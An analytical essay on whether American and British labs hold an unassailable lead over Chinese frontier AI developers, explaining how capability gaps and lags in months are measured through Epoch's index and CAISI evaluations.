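# Do US and UK labs hold an unassailable lead in frontier AI, and how could that be tested?

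## What would an unassailable lead be?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date, and the frontier is the level of capability the best of them has reached. American companies, one of which runs its main AI laboratory from London, have set that level for years, with Chinese companies behind them. Throughout 2026, well-informed people disagreed about how close behind the Chinese companies were and whether they could ever get ahead, often while looking at the same models.

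In April, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reported that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead as of March. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) in July, the day after Moonshot AI of Beijing released its Kimi K3 model. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record.

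The lead looks different when measured in months. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that score, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the newest standings, from late 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47.

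The two sides disagree about the size of the lead partly because they trust different tests. They also use different units, and a small difference in score can correspond to a delay of many months. An unassailable lead is one that can't be lost, and even a perfect measurement of today's gap wouldn't settle whether this one can be.

### Who builds the models

OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among these three companies. Two American developers, Meta (the owner of Facebook) and xAI (Elon Musk's company), are also close enough to matter. xAI, which some newspapers now call SpaceXAI, makes Grok.

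The Chinese side includes more companies. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and its R1 model of January 2025 convinced many people that China had caught up. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models; researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019, and it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Alibaba makes Qwen. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes several AI products, including Seedance, which Gul counts among the most capable video generators. Gul lists another dozen companies, including Meituan, a food-delivery company. Their AI businesses are small next to those of their American rivals. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

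Most of the Chinese developers release their best models with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. The leading American models are mostly closed, which means customers send requests to the company's servers and never get a copy of the model. The best-known developer outside both countries is Mistral, in France.

Britain's part in the lead depends on one laboratory, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but is owned by Alphabet, Google's American parent company. Epoch AI's table of models lists DeepMind under both countries, while Epoch's headline finding counts Gemini, DeepMind's model, as American. The classification matters because Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154 on Epoch's index, against 152 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a month later (the error ranges overlap). A laboratory run from London has therefore been at or near the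 top, and whether Britain can claim a share of the lead depends on whether one counts by location or by ownership.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) evaluates models but does not build frontier ones. The Decoder reports that the institute estimates open models trail by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

### Gap, lag and catch-up time

All these comparisons start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. People use the scores in different ways, and "behind" can refer to several different quantities. Gan (2026) distinguishes these quantities in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of a pause in AI development.

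The capability gap is the difference between two developers' best models, in points on a common scale. The calendar lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current level, which anyone can calculate from past scores and release dates. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own servers. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which is a lag of six months. The same model can have different lags for different capabilities. In cyber tasks, the closest match was Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, so the lag was only four months.

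Catch-up time is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level or, in Gan's version, how many months the leader could make no progress and still be ahead. Nobody can measure it from a chart, because it depends on how fast the follower improves from now on.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. Firm A leads with 160 points and gains one point a month, as it has for the past year. Firm B is far behind but gains 1.5 points a month. Firm C is close behind and gains one point a month.

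| | Today | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 160 | 172 | 184 |
| Firm B | 148 | 166 | 184 |
| Firm C | 157 | 169 | 181 |

A's lead over C lasts longer than its lead over B, even though C's calendar lag today is only three months and B's is twelve. B's lag halves within a year and disappears within two, while C's stays at three months for as long as the speeds hold. B's catch-up time today is eight months, shorter than its lag, because B moves faster than A did over the same stretch.

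C's position is stable, but that doesn't make A's lead unassailable. If C could find the money or ideas to gain 1.25 points a month instead of one, it would catch up with A in a year.

The example leaves out a central part of Gan's model, which is that followers learn from leaders. Gan assumes a follower with a calendar lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve. Catching up takes twice as long as the lag because, in the model, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge that reaches it from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to learn as it closes in, so its progress slows. The 81% is the value the model needs to reconcile six months with twelve. Gan took both of those figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured either one. But the reasoning that a follower may be much slower on its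 own than it looks while trailing does not depend on these particular numbers.

The same logic means that a shrinking gap need not end in overtaking. In Gan's model, the follower gets closer but never passes as long as the leader moves at least as fast as the follower's own research would carry it without borrowed knowledge. Catch-up time can also fall while the gap in points stays the same. Suppose both countries stop improving their AI models for two years while their compute, the chips and running time used to train and operate AI, keeps growing. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 because it could restart with far more compute.

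### Three claims that sound alike

"The US is ahead" can be a remark about this week's rankings, a forecast, or a claim about what is possible, and each needs very different evidence.

**The present lead.** The modest claim is that the labs are ahead now. One rival model that beat every American model across a broad set of tests, by more than the margin of error, would refute it. Rival models have come close. According to Stanford HAI, DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that Kimi K3 was third on Artificial Analysis's ranking in July, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and had dropped to ninth by mid-September after a run of American releases. The July headlines looked hasty within two months, and the September ranking may now be out of date too.

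However, rankings cover only models the public can use. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models in-house for months, whereas Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. It therefore adds two months to the American lead, though this figure is a personal estimate. If US labs do hold back their best models, a Chinese model could top every public ranking and still not be the best in the world.

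**The dated lead.** A bolder claim is that the labs will stay ahead until a stated date or until a stated capability exists. Gan's "keeping the lead" is an example, since it requires the leader to stay in front until it builds AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A rival would refute the claim by overtaking the labs before that point. If the speaker names neither a date nor a capability, the claim can't be refuted.

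Forecasts of this kind are usually conditional. Anthropic, which has a stake in the matter, has set out two scenarios for 2028, and in one of them China catches up with America or even overtakes it. Anthropic says America's task now is largely to avoid squandering its advantage. That is a sensible view of a strong position, but it implies that a rival could still take the advantage.

AI Futures Project gives an even clearer case of a lead that may last without being safe. Its forecasters expect the gap between the US and China to stay the same size. But they also note that both countries' chips are spread across many companies. Google has only about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI has 5–10%, and DeepSeek has barely 1%. They write that if China concentrated its compute in a single project better than the US does, it could catch up or even establish a lead. In forecasting a steady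 gap, they are therefore partly forecasting that China won't do this.

An **unassailable lead** is one that no feasible effort by a rival could overcome. Sports writers call a football team's lead unassailable once the remaining matches are worth fewer points than the gap, because the team would stay top even if it lost them all and its rival won them all. This calculation assumes the rival's best possible results and depends on the season having an end.

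AI development has no agreed endpoint at which a lead becomes final. Anyone who calls the lead unassailable therefore has to name one, such as a capability that would settle the contest for good, or explain why the rival's best feasible effort would always be too slow. They also have to say what "feasible" includes, such as how much money the rival may spend, over how many years, and whether it may smuggle chips or copy from the leader's models. They must also say whether the leader keeps developing at full speed or might slow down for its own reasons. Depending on how favorable these assumptions are to the rival, almost any lead could count as unassailable or almost none could.

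Once those terms are fixed, one workable plan for overtaking the leader is enough to refute the claim, even if nobody carries out the plan. Staying ahead never proves it, since the rankings after ten years would look the same whether rivals couldn't catch up or didn't try hard enough. This distinction matters for China. Chan testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, healthcare and government services rather than to build artificial general intelligence. Chinese labs plainly do compete at the frontier, but if the state has concentrated its support elsewhere, their present lag is weaker evidence of what China could do if its leaders changed their minds.

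Labs could hold the present lead or the dated lead and still be overtaken later. Only the claim about feasible effort rules this out, so only that claim describes an unassailable lead. Much of the evidence people offer for such a lead, especially rankings, supports only the claim that the labs are ahead now.

### Leads in other things

Having the best model is also different from being the stronger country in AI. Stanford HAI credits the US with more top-tier models and higher-impact patents, and China with more publications, citations, patents and industrial robots. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, against $12.4 billion in China, though *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) cautions that the Chinese figure leaves out large state-run funds. The US ranks 24th in the world in the share of people who use generative AI.

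*Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) combines such factors into a seven-part index that gives the US 68.1 points and China 59.4. Technical performance, the part that covers frontier models, has a weight of only 15% and puts the US 2.9 points ahead. China's 2.9-point advantage in "social impact", meaning how far AI has spread through daily life, offsets that lead. The 8.7-point total gap is not a measure of the US lead in models, since policy and governance contribute more to it than models do.

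Price and adoption cause the most confusion, because a slightly weaker model can win on either. Axios reported that Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in one text ranking while costing 40% less. Prime's *Китай обгоняет США в гонке ИИ за счет дешевых моделей, пишет Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg piece, cites Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security on the worry in Washington that America may keep the best technology but lose influence over much of the world. That could well happen while the frontier lead remained intact.

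Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks that Americans group all these races together out of anxiety and then conclude that China is winning the frontier race. She separates AI's outputs, such as sales and adoption, from its inputs, such as talent, data and electricity, and finds most of China's advantages irrelevant or overstated. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but it lacks the advanced chips without which that power is of little use.

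Her verdicts, though, apply only to the fairly short period in which the US might choose to slow down, a matter of months. Spare electricity may indeed matter little over that time. But the claim that no feasible effort could ever overtake the leader has no time limit, and a rival could eventually draw on its power stations, engineers and factories in such an effort.

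## How is a lead measured in months?

To measure a lead in months, we need to know what level each model has reached and when. Raw test percentages are a poor guide to that level. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning the best models all score too close to the top to be distinguished. Evaluators then move on to harder tests, so this year's models and those of two years ago have often never answered the same questions. CAISI and Epoch AI both address this with a method borrowed from school examinations.

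### Grading models like students

Suppose Ann gets 12 questions right on one exam paper and Ben gets 15 right on another. Nobody can tell from those scores alone who is better. But if enough other students answered questions from both papers, an examiner can work out which paper was harder and put Ann and Ben on one scale. The statistical method for doing this, item response theory, estimates the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

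CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions, and uses the simplest version of the method. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. This version is called "one-parameter" because tasks differ only in difficulty.

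The formula is easier to use with odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure and equal e^(θ − δ). The ratio of two models' odds on the same task depends only on the gap between the models, because the task's difficulty cancels out. If the better model has ten times the odds on an easy task, it also has ten times the odds on a hard one.

CAISI reports capability in Elo points, after the rating system used in chess. Every 200 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by about 3.16, so 400 points multiply them by ten. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes 400 points as a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task. That can't be right in general, because a model that solves a task half the time can't solve it ten times as often.

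In CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the Chinese model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The gap of 460 points means a factor of 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's odds are 14 to 1, and it succeeds about 93% of the time. Other starting points give quite different percentages:

| DeepSeek V4 Pro solves the task | GPT-5.5 solves the task | Difference |
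|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 61% | 51 points |
| 50% of the time | 93% | 43 points |
| 90% of the time | 99% | 9 points |

The same gap in capability can look large on one benchmark and small on another, so a table of raw percentages can make two models look level. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and DeepSeek's model 90%. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, they scored 78% and 44%. Part of the difference arises because GPT-5.5 is already near the maximum score on GPQA-Diamond.

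Each of the two Elo scores has a 95% margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the gap is uncertain by about 40 points, and the factor of 14 could be between 11 and 18. The formula's simplicity is a larger worry than the margin. It implies that GPT-5.5 has the same advantage in mathematics as in hacking, which is clearly false, so the 460 points are an average. CAISI gives equal weight to each of its five subject areas, and to each benchmark within an area. Giving most of the weight to mathematics would produce a smaller gap, because the two models were within a few percentage points of each other in that area.

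### How Epoch builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rests on the same idea but works with a model's overall score on each benchmark instead of its answers to single tasks. It also adds a parameter. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the formula is

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The difficulty is the ECI at which a model should score 50%. The slope describes how quickly scores rise around that point.

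Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4), WeirdML with a shallow slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a steep slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. So a rise of 20 percentage points on one test can reflect as much progress as a rise of 47 on another. A steep benchmark is good at separating models near its own difficulty but nearly useless elsewhere, because models far below that level score close to zero and models far above it score close to 100%.

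According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, since scores at the extremes contain little information. The calculation does not use release dates, countries or computing power, so it does not assume that newer or American models are better.

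The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. Google DeepMind paid for the paper behind the index, and some of its researchers helped write it, which is slightly awkward because the index ranks DeepMind's models. But Epoch has full rights over the index and publishes the code, so outsiders can check the results.

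Sources disagree about whether a point means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* states that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals. It compares the index with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

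I think the objection is a good one against gaps in points, but much weaker against lags in months. Stretching part of the scale would change the distances between models, but not their order or the dates when the leader passed each one.

### Three ways to count the months

Once scores are on a common scale, the follower's lag is the time since the leader had the score that the follower has now. That date is hard to identify because the frontier moves in jumps, one release at a time, and there is almost never an American model with exactly the follower's score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes three ways to handle this problem and applies them to Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026.

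One can count a follower's lag from the release of the frontier model just above its level. This tends to make the lag too short, because the leader probably passed the follower's level some time before releasing the better model. Counting from the frontier model just below makes the lag too long, because the leader had not yet reached the follower's level by then. The true lag should lie between the two estimates. This range is narrow when the leaders release models every few weeks, but it can be too wide to be useful when they have gone a long time without a release.

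The remaining option is to draw a smooth trend line through each country's record-setting models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers this because it favors neither side and shows whether the lag is growing or shrinking. But the result depends on the type of curve, and a smooth line hides sudden changes. If Kimi K3 were a real leap for China, the trend line would be slow to show it because the line also runs through weaker earlier models.

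Epoch AI had not yet published a score for Kimi K3 when scaling01 wrote, so scaling01 computed one from the available benchmark results. That score was 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. Epoch AI's own score, in data from 1 September 2026, is 157.3, with a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7. The last column below shows the results of applying the same methods to the newer data.

| Method | Kimi K3 compared with | Lag, July estimate | Lag, September data |
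|---|---|---|---|
| Next frontier model above | GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March 2026) | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |
| Next frontier model below | GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February 2026) | 5.3 months | 5.3 months |
| In proportion between the two | Both | 5.3 months | 4.9 months |
| Trend lines | The American trend | 6.1 months (Chinese trend) | 5.1 months (Kimi K3's own score) |

The two trend figures compare different things. scaling01 compared the two countries' trend lines. The 5.1-month figure compares Kimi K3's score of 157.3 with Epoch's trend line for frontier models, which passed that score around 10 February. Kimi K3 probably scored somewhat above China's trend, and only the second calculation fully reflects that.

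Kimi K3's score rose by almost two points between July and September, but its bracket did not change, because Epoch re-estimates every model when new results come in and the neighboring American scores moved too. Scores from different editions of the index should not be mixed. Looking up the July score in the September table, for example, would place Kimi K3 below GPT-5.3 Codex and give a lag of 5.3 to 7.1 months.

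CAISI got its figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro by fitting trend lines to the frontier models among 35 models tested on 16 benchmarks. As a check, it looked for the American model with the most similar performance, which was GPT-5, then about eight months old. GPT-5.5 came out the day before DeepSeek's model, so the frontier had gained very roughly 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that pace, the odds of solving a given task triple about every three and a half months.

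Finding the closest match is the easiest method to explain, and CAISI (2026) used it again for GLM-5.2. But a "similar" model could be slightly better or slightly worse, so the reader can't tell whether the resulting figure is an upper or a lower bound on the lead.

### An eight-point gap and a four-month lag

Two of Epoch AI's figures for how far open-weight models trail the frontier seem inconsistent. Epoch compared the best open-weight model with the best model of any kind on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, and found that the open model was on average 8 points and four months behind. But Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the frontier's pace at about 15 points a year, and the September data put it at 14. At those rates, 8 points take 6.4 to 6.9 months.

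Most of the difference comes from Epoch's rule for when an open model has caught up. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch draws many random samples from its benchmark results and recalculates the whole index for each one, a technique called bootstrapping. An open model counts as level with an older frontier model if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. Epoch therefore counts the open model as having caught up unless the results clearly show that the older one is better. The 8 points are the average difference between the two best scores, with no such allowance for uncertainty.

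For example, the best open model at the end of May was Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points in the data Epoch used then. The overall leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, had 159.4, a gap of 7.8 points. The first frontier model to score higher than Kimi K2.6 was Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025. Counting from that date, the lag on 28 May was 6.3 months.

Suppose Kimi K2.6 also beat Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro in 5% of the recalculations, which is plausible because GPT-5.2 Pro was only 2.6 points above it. The lag would then be counted from 5 February, when the next frontier model, GPT-5.3 Codex, came out. It would drop to 3.7 months, although the gap would still be 7.8 points.

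Epoch's averages fit this explanation. If Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher, the average lag would be six months instead of four. That leaves a difference of less than a month to explain, and rounding could account for some of it. Epoch also counts from the arrival of the next better model, the approach that gives the shortest lag.

The later data on Kimi K2.6 also support measuring the lead in months. In the September edition of the index, the same two models are 10.7 points apart instead of 7.8. But Gemini 3 Pro is still the first frontier model to score above Kimi K2.6, so the strict lag on 28 May is still 6.3 months.

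To compare American and Chinese models, Epoch AI used another rule, which treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point. This small allowance can change the measured lag considerably. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro has 149.2 points in the September data. Without the allowance, its lag at release was 8.5 months, counting from GPT-5. With the allowance, GPT-5 counts as equal, so the lag is counted from the next better model, GPT-5 Pro, and is 6.5 months.

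GPT-5 Pro is just 1.05 points ahead. If it had scored a tenth of a point lower, it would also have counted as equal, and the lag would have been 5.2 months. The frontier barely rose between August and November 2025, so small differences in score can change the measured lag by months.

Epoch reports an average lag of seven months for Chinese models and a lag of four months for open models. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open, but the two figures don't contradict each other because they were calculated using different rules and cover different periods.

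Converting points into months also requires knowing how fast the frontier was moving. Before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, Epoch's trend rose by only 6 points a year. At that speed, an 8-point gap equals 16 months. If the leader's pace then more than doubles and the follower stays 8 points behind, the lag in months shrinks by more than half.

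### Where the errors come from

The brackets for Kimi K3 treat its score as exact, but Epoch gives it a 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7. At the bottom of that interval, Kimi K3 would fall between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, with a lag of 7.1 to 7.9 months. At the top, it would fall between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, with a lag of 2.8 to 4.4 months. The estimate of about five months is therefore the middle of a range from roughly three to eight. The true range may differ a little, because the American scores are also uncertain and models tested on the same benchmarks tend to share errors.

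Scores for a single skill can rest on even less evidence. CAISI estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber capability from one benchmark with 41 tasks, because how the model was hosted limited which tests CAISI could run. It therefore reported a wider uncertainty interval for Kimi K3 than for other models.

The measured lead also depends on which date is used for each model. Epoch's data on open and closed models give OpenAI's o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. The lag of a model that matched o3 would be almost four months longer if counted from the publication date than from the release date.

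A laboratory may finish a model well before launching it, and outsiders rarely learn when. Anthropic's system card shows that employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. scaling01 still used the launch date, which is reasonable because nobody knows the equivalent internal dates for the other models. If every company waited equally long, the delays would cancel out, so the measured lag is wrong only to the extent that one side waits longer than the other.

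A model's score also depends partly on how evaluators run the test, including how many tokens (short pieces of words) the model may produce while working and what software it has for running programs and using tools. CAISI allowed one million weighted tokens for PortBench and its main cyber benchmark, and half that for SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repairs. It notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in token limits, instructions and software. These differences have a limited effect on comparisons in which CAISI treats every model alike, but a larger one when someone compares CAISI's score for one model with a developer's own announced score for another.

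Refusals are a newer problem. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block some requests, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators handled these refusals differently. An evaluator could count a refusal as a failure or pass the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Fable 5 fell back on the older model in roughly 8% of tasks. CAISI had the safeguards on the closed American models switched off for its cyber tests alongside Kimi K3. This is the right choice for finding out what the models can do, but ordinary customers get the version with safeguards, and for them the American lead may be smaller.

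The last difficulty is that a single score combines many skills. Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cyber, and gives the example of a model with 160 points in mathematics and 155 overall. At the frontier's recent pace, those five points equal about four months of progress. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* scores each model on four abilities instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI, which no single scale of difficulty can represent.

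An average can hide large differences between skills, as it does for Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it took first place in a ranking of models by how much people like the web pages they build, ahead of every American model tested. Epoch's index leaves out rankings of this type because they don't produce a score between 0 and 1, so Kimi K3's best result doesn't count toward its ECI. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics, it solved about 39% of the problems, while some American models solved close to 90%. scaling01 found that its FrontierMath results were behind those of GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old at the time, so Kimi K3 was more than seven months behind the American frontier in mathematics even though it was ahead in building web pages.

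## How far behind are Chinese models?

Most measurements since 2025 have put the best Chinese models roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones. But estimates of the gap at a given time can differ by several months, which makes it hard to tell whether China is catching up.

### The DeepSeek shock

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. According to the Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, the release erased $1 trillion from American capital markets. The chipmaker Nvidia briefly lost 17% of its value, and the Nasdaq fell 3.1% in a day.

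Investors were reacting partly to R1's quality. DeepSeek reported that R1 matched a version of OpenAI's o1 that was only five weeks old on several mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek also released R1 for free.

The apparent cost of R1 was just as surprising. Mynavi News' *中国AIは本当にOpenAIに追いついたのか？* (2026) traces the famous figure of about $5.6 million to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underneath R1. The report gives 2.788 million hours of chip time for the main training run, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The figure is neither what DeepSeek paid nor the cost of all the research that led to the model. Even so, R1 shook the belief that only a few giant companies with huge supplies of the newest chips could compete at the frontier.

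R1 later scored slightly lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index than DeepSeek's claims had suggested. It has 139.3 points in the December 2025 data, while o1-mini has 136.6 and o1 has 142.7 in Epoch AI's more recent list of record-setting models. Comparing scores from two editions is rough, but R1 was probably better than o1-mini, released 4.3 months earlier, and worse than o1, released 1.1 months earlier. This suggests a lag of one to four months, which was still very short.

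### Epoch's two series

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. R1's lag was at the short end of that range, if measured from the release of o1-mini. No leading Chinese release since R1 has been close to 14 months behind, so the longest gap probably dates from 2023 or 2024.

Epoch AI's other series compares open-weight models with the frontier. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months for the period to October 2025 and puts it at four months since January 2026. The increase is too small to count as a trend, because the choice of counting rule alone can change the 2026 figure by two months.

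The leading open-weight models in early 2026 were Chinese, so the open-weight series for that period effectively tracks China's best models too. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January, scored 148.2, while OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 140.8. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and then Kimi K2.6 raised the open-weight record in April. Including China's closed models makes little difference, since Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus was less than a point ahead of Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 passed Qwen a week later.

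China's best model must be at least as good as its best open model. So whenever the world's best open model is Chinese, China's lag can't be longer than the open-weight lag, provided both are counted the same way over the same period. Epoch's figures of seven months for China and four for open models don't meet that condition. Under the strict rule, the open-weight lag is six months, much closer to China's seven.

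### What CAISI found

CAISI's evaluations are the main official source on the lag, though the early ones reported test scores and didn't estimate the lag in months. In September 2025, CAISI published results for three DeepSeek models (R1, its May update and V3.1) and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. The difference was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

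Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but CAISI judged it only a modest improvement on V3.1.

The scores can be roughly converted into months of lag. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 56% and Anthropic's Opus 4 solved 67%. Opus 4 was already five and a half months old when the Kimi model came out, so the Kimi model was further behind than that on this test. But on one of the two mathematics tests, it narrowly beat GPT-5, which was three months old. Epoch's December data give a general lag of about seven months for Kimi K2 Thinking.

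CAISI's best-known figure is for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, which it placed about eight months behind American models on its own benchmark suite. DeepSeek's report compared the model with American rivals on benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen. CAISI wrote that, by those results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

CAISI's comparison of V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 shows where the other six months come from. On six of the nine benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and software repair, the two models were within five percentage points of each other, and DeepSeek's was ahead on four. Judged on those six alone, DeepSeek would seem to have nearly caught up. But its model was 14 to 17 points behind on the other three: a set of hacking challenges, the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and CAISI's unpublished PortBench. DeepSeek's report included none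 of these three.

Z.ai's description of GLM-5.2 in June also implied a smaller gap than CAISI found. In a passage about coding, Z.ai placed the model's capability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

CAISI's figures are weak evidence that China's lag shrank from eight months to six between April and June, because GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were nearly level. On the seven non-cyber tests in CAISI's July report, their scores differed by at most 2.1 points, well within the margin of error. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower, which is a bigger effect than the difference between the models.

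CAISI had also changed its test suite between April and July, dropping abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek's weak areas. The two-month improvement may therefore be due as much to the choice of tests and GLM-5.2's better hacking as to any general progress.

### Can CAISI be trusted?

There is good reason to be wary of these evaluations, because CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which has a stake in the results. Part of CAISI's mission is to advance American leadership in AI. In the announcement of the September 2025 results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind."

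Outsiders also can't rerun all of the tests. When CAISI published its V4 Pro results, it had promised a full description of PortBench but not yet released one. Keeping the questions secret prevents developers from training on them, but it also means readers have to trust CAISI's scores.

The cost comparisons are open to criticism too. In September 2025, CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. For V4 Pro, CAISI excluded American models that were much worse on public benchmarks or much more expensive per token. That left only GPT-5.4 mini, which CAISI compared with V4 Pro on seven of the nine benchmarks.

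This criticism doesn't affect the estimated lag, which isn't calculated from cost. The V4 Pro comparison didn't favor the American side either, since DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks. Its costs ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. Comparing the full cost of a solved task is fairer than comparing prices per token, because Chinese models tend to use far more tokens. Hindustan Times reports that GLM-5.2 cost more than systems from Anthropic and OpenAI on one software engineering benchmark.

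CAISI responds to the charge of bias by saying that it committed to its overall suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks by their results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. These safeguards make it unlikely that CAISI dropped tests on which DeepSeek did well or ran the model incorrectly by mistake. But an evaluator with an interest in the answer can still favor one side when it designs the suite.

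Similar estimates from outside the US government give better reason to trust CAISI's eight-month estimate. Epoch's index puts V4 Pro 6.5 to 8.5 months behind, depending on how one treats near-ties. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times. CAISI uses both kinds of test, so its estimate is about what one would expect.

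The eight-month figure may overstate China's lag because it describes DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which may not have been the best Chinese model. V4 Pro was the most capable one CAISI had evaluated at the time, but Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days earlier, and Epoch's index ranks Kimi K2.6 higher. The first frontier model above Kimi K2.6 on that index was Gemini 3 Pro, which was then only five months old. So China was five or six months behind on Epoch's scale in the same week that DeepSeek was about eight months behind.

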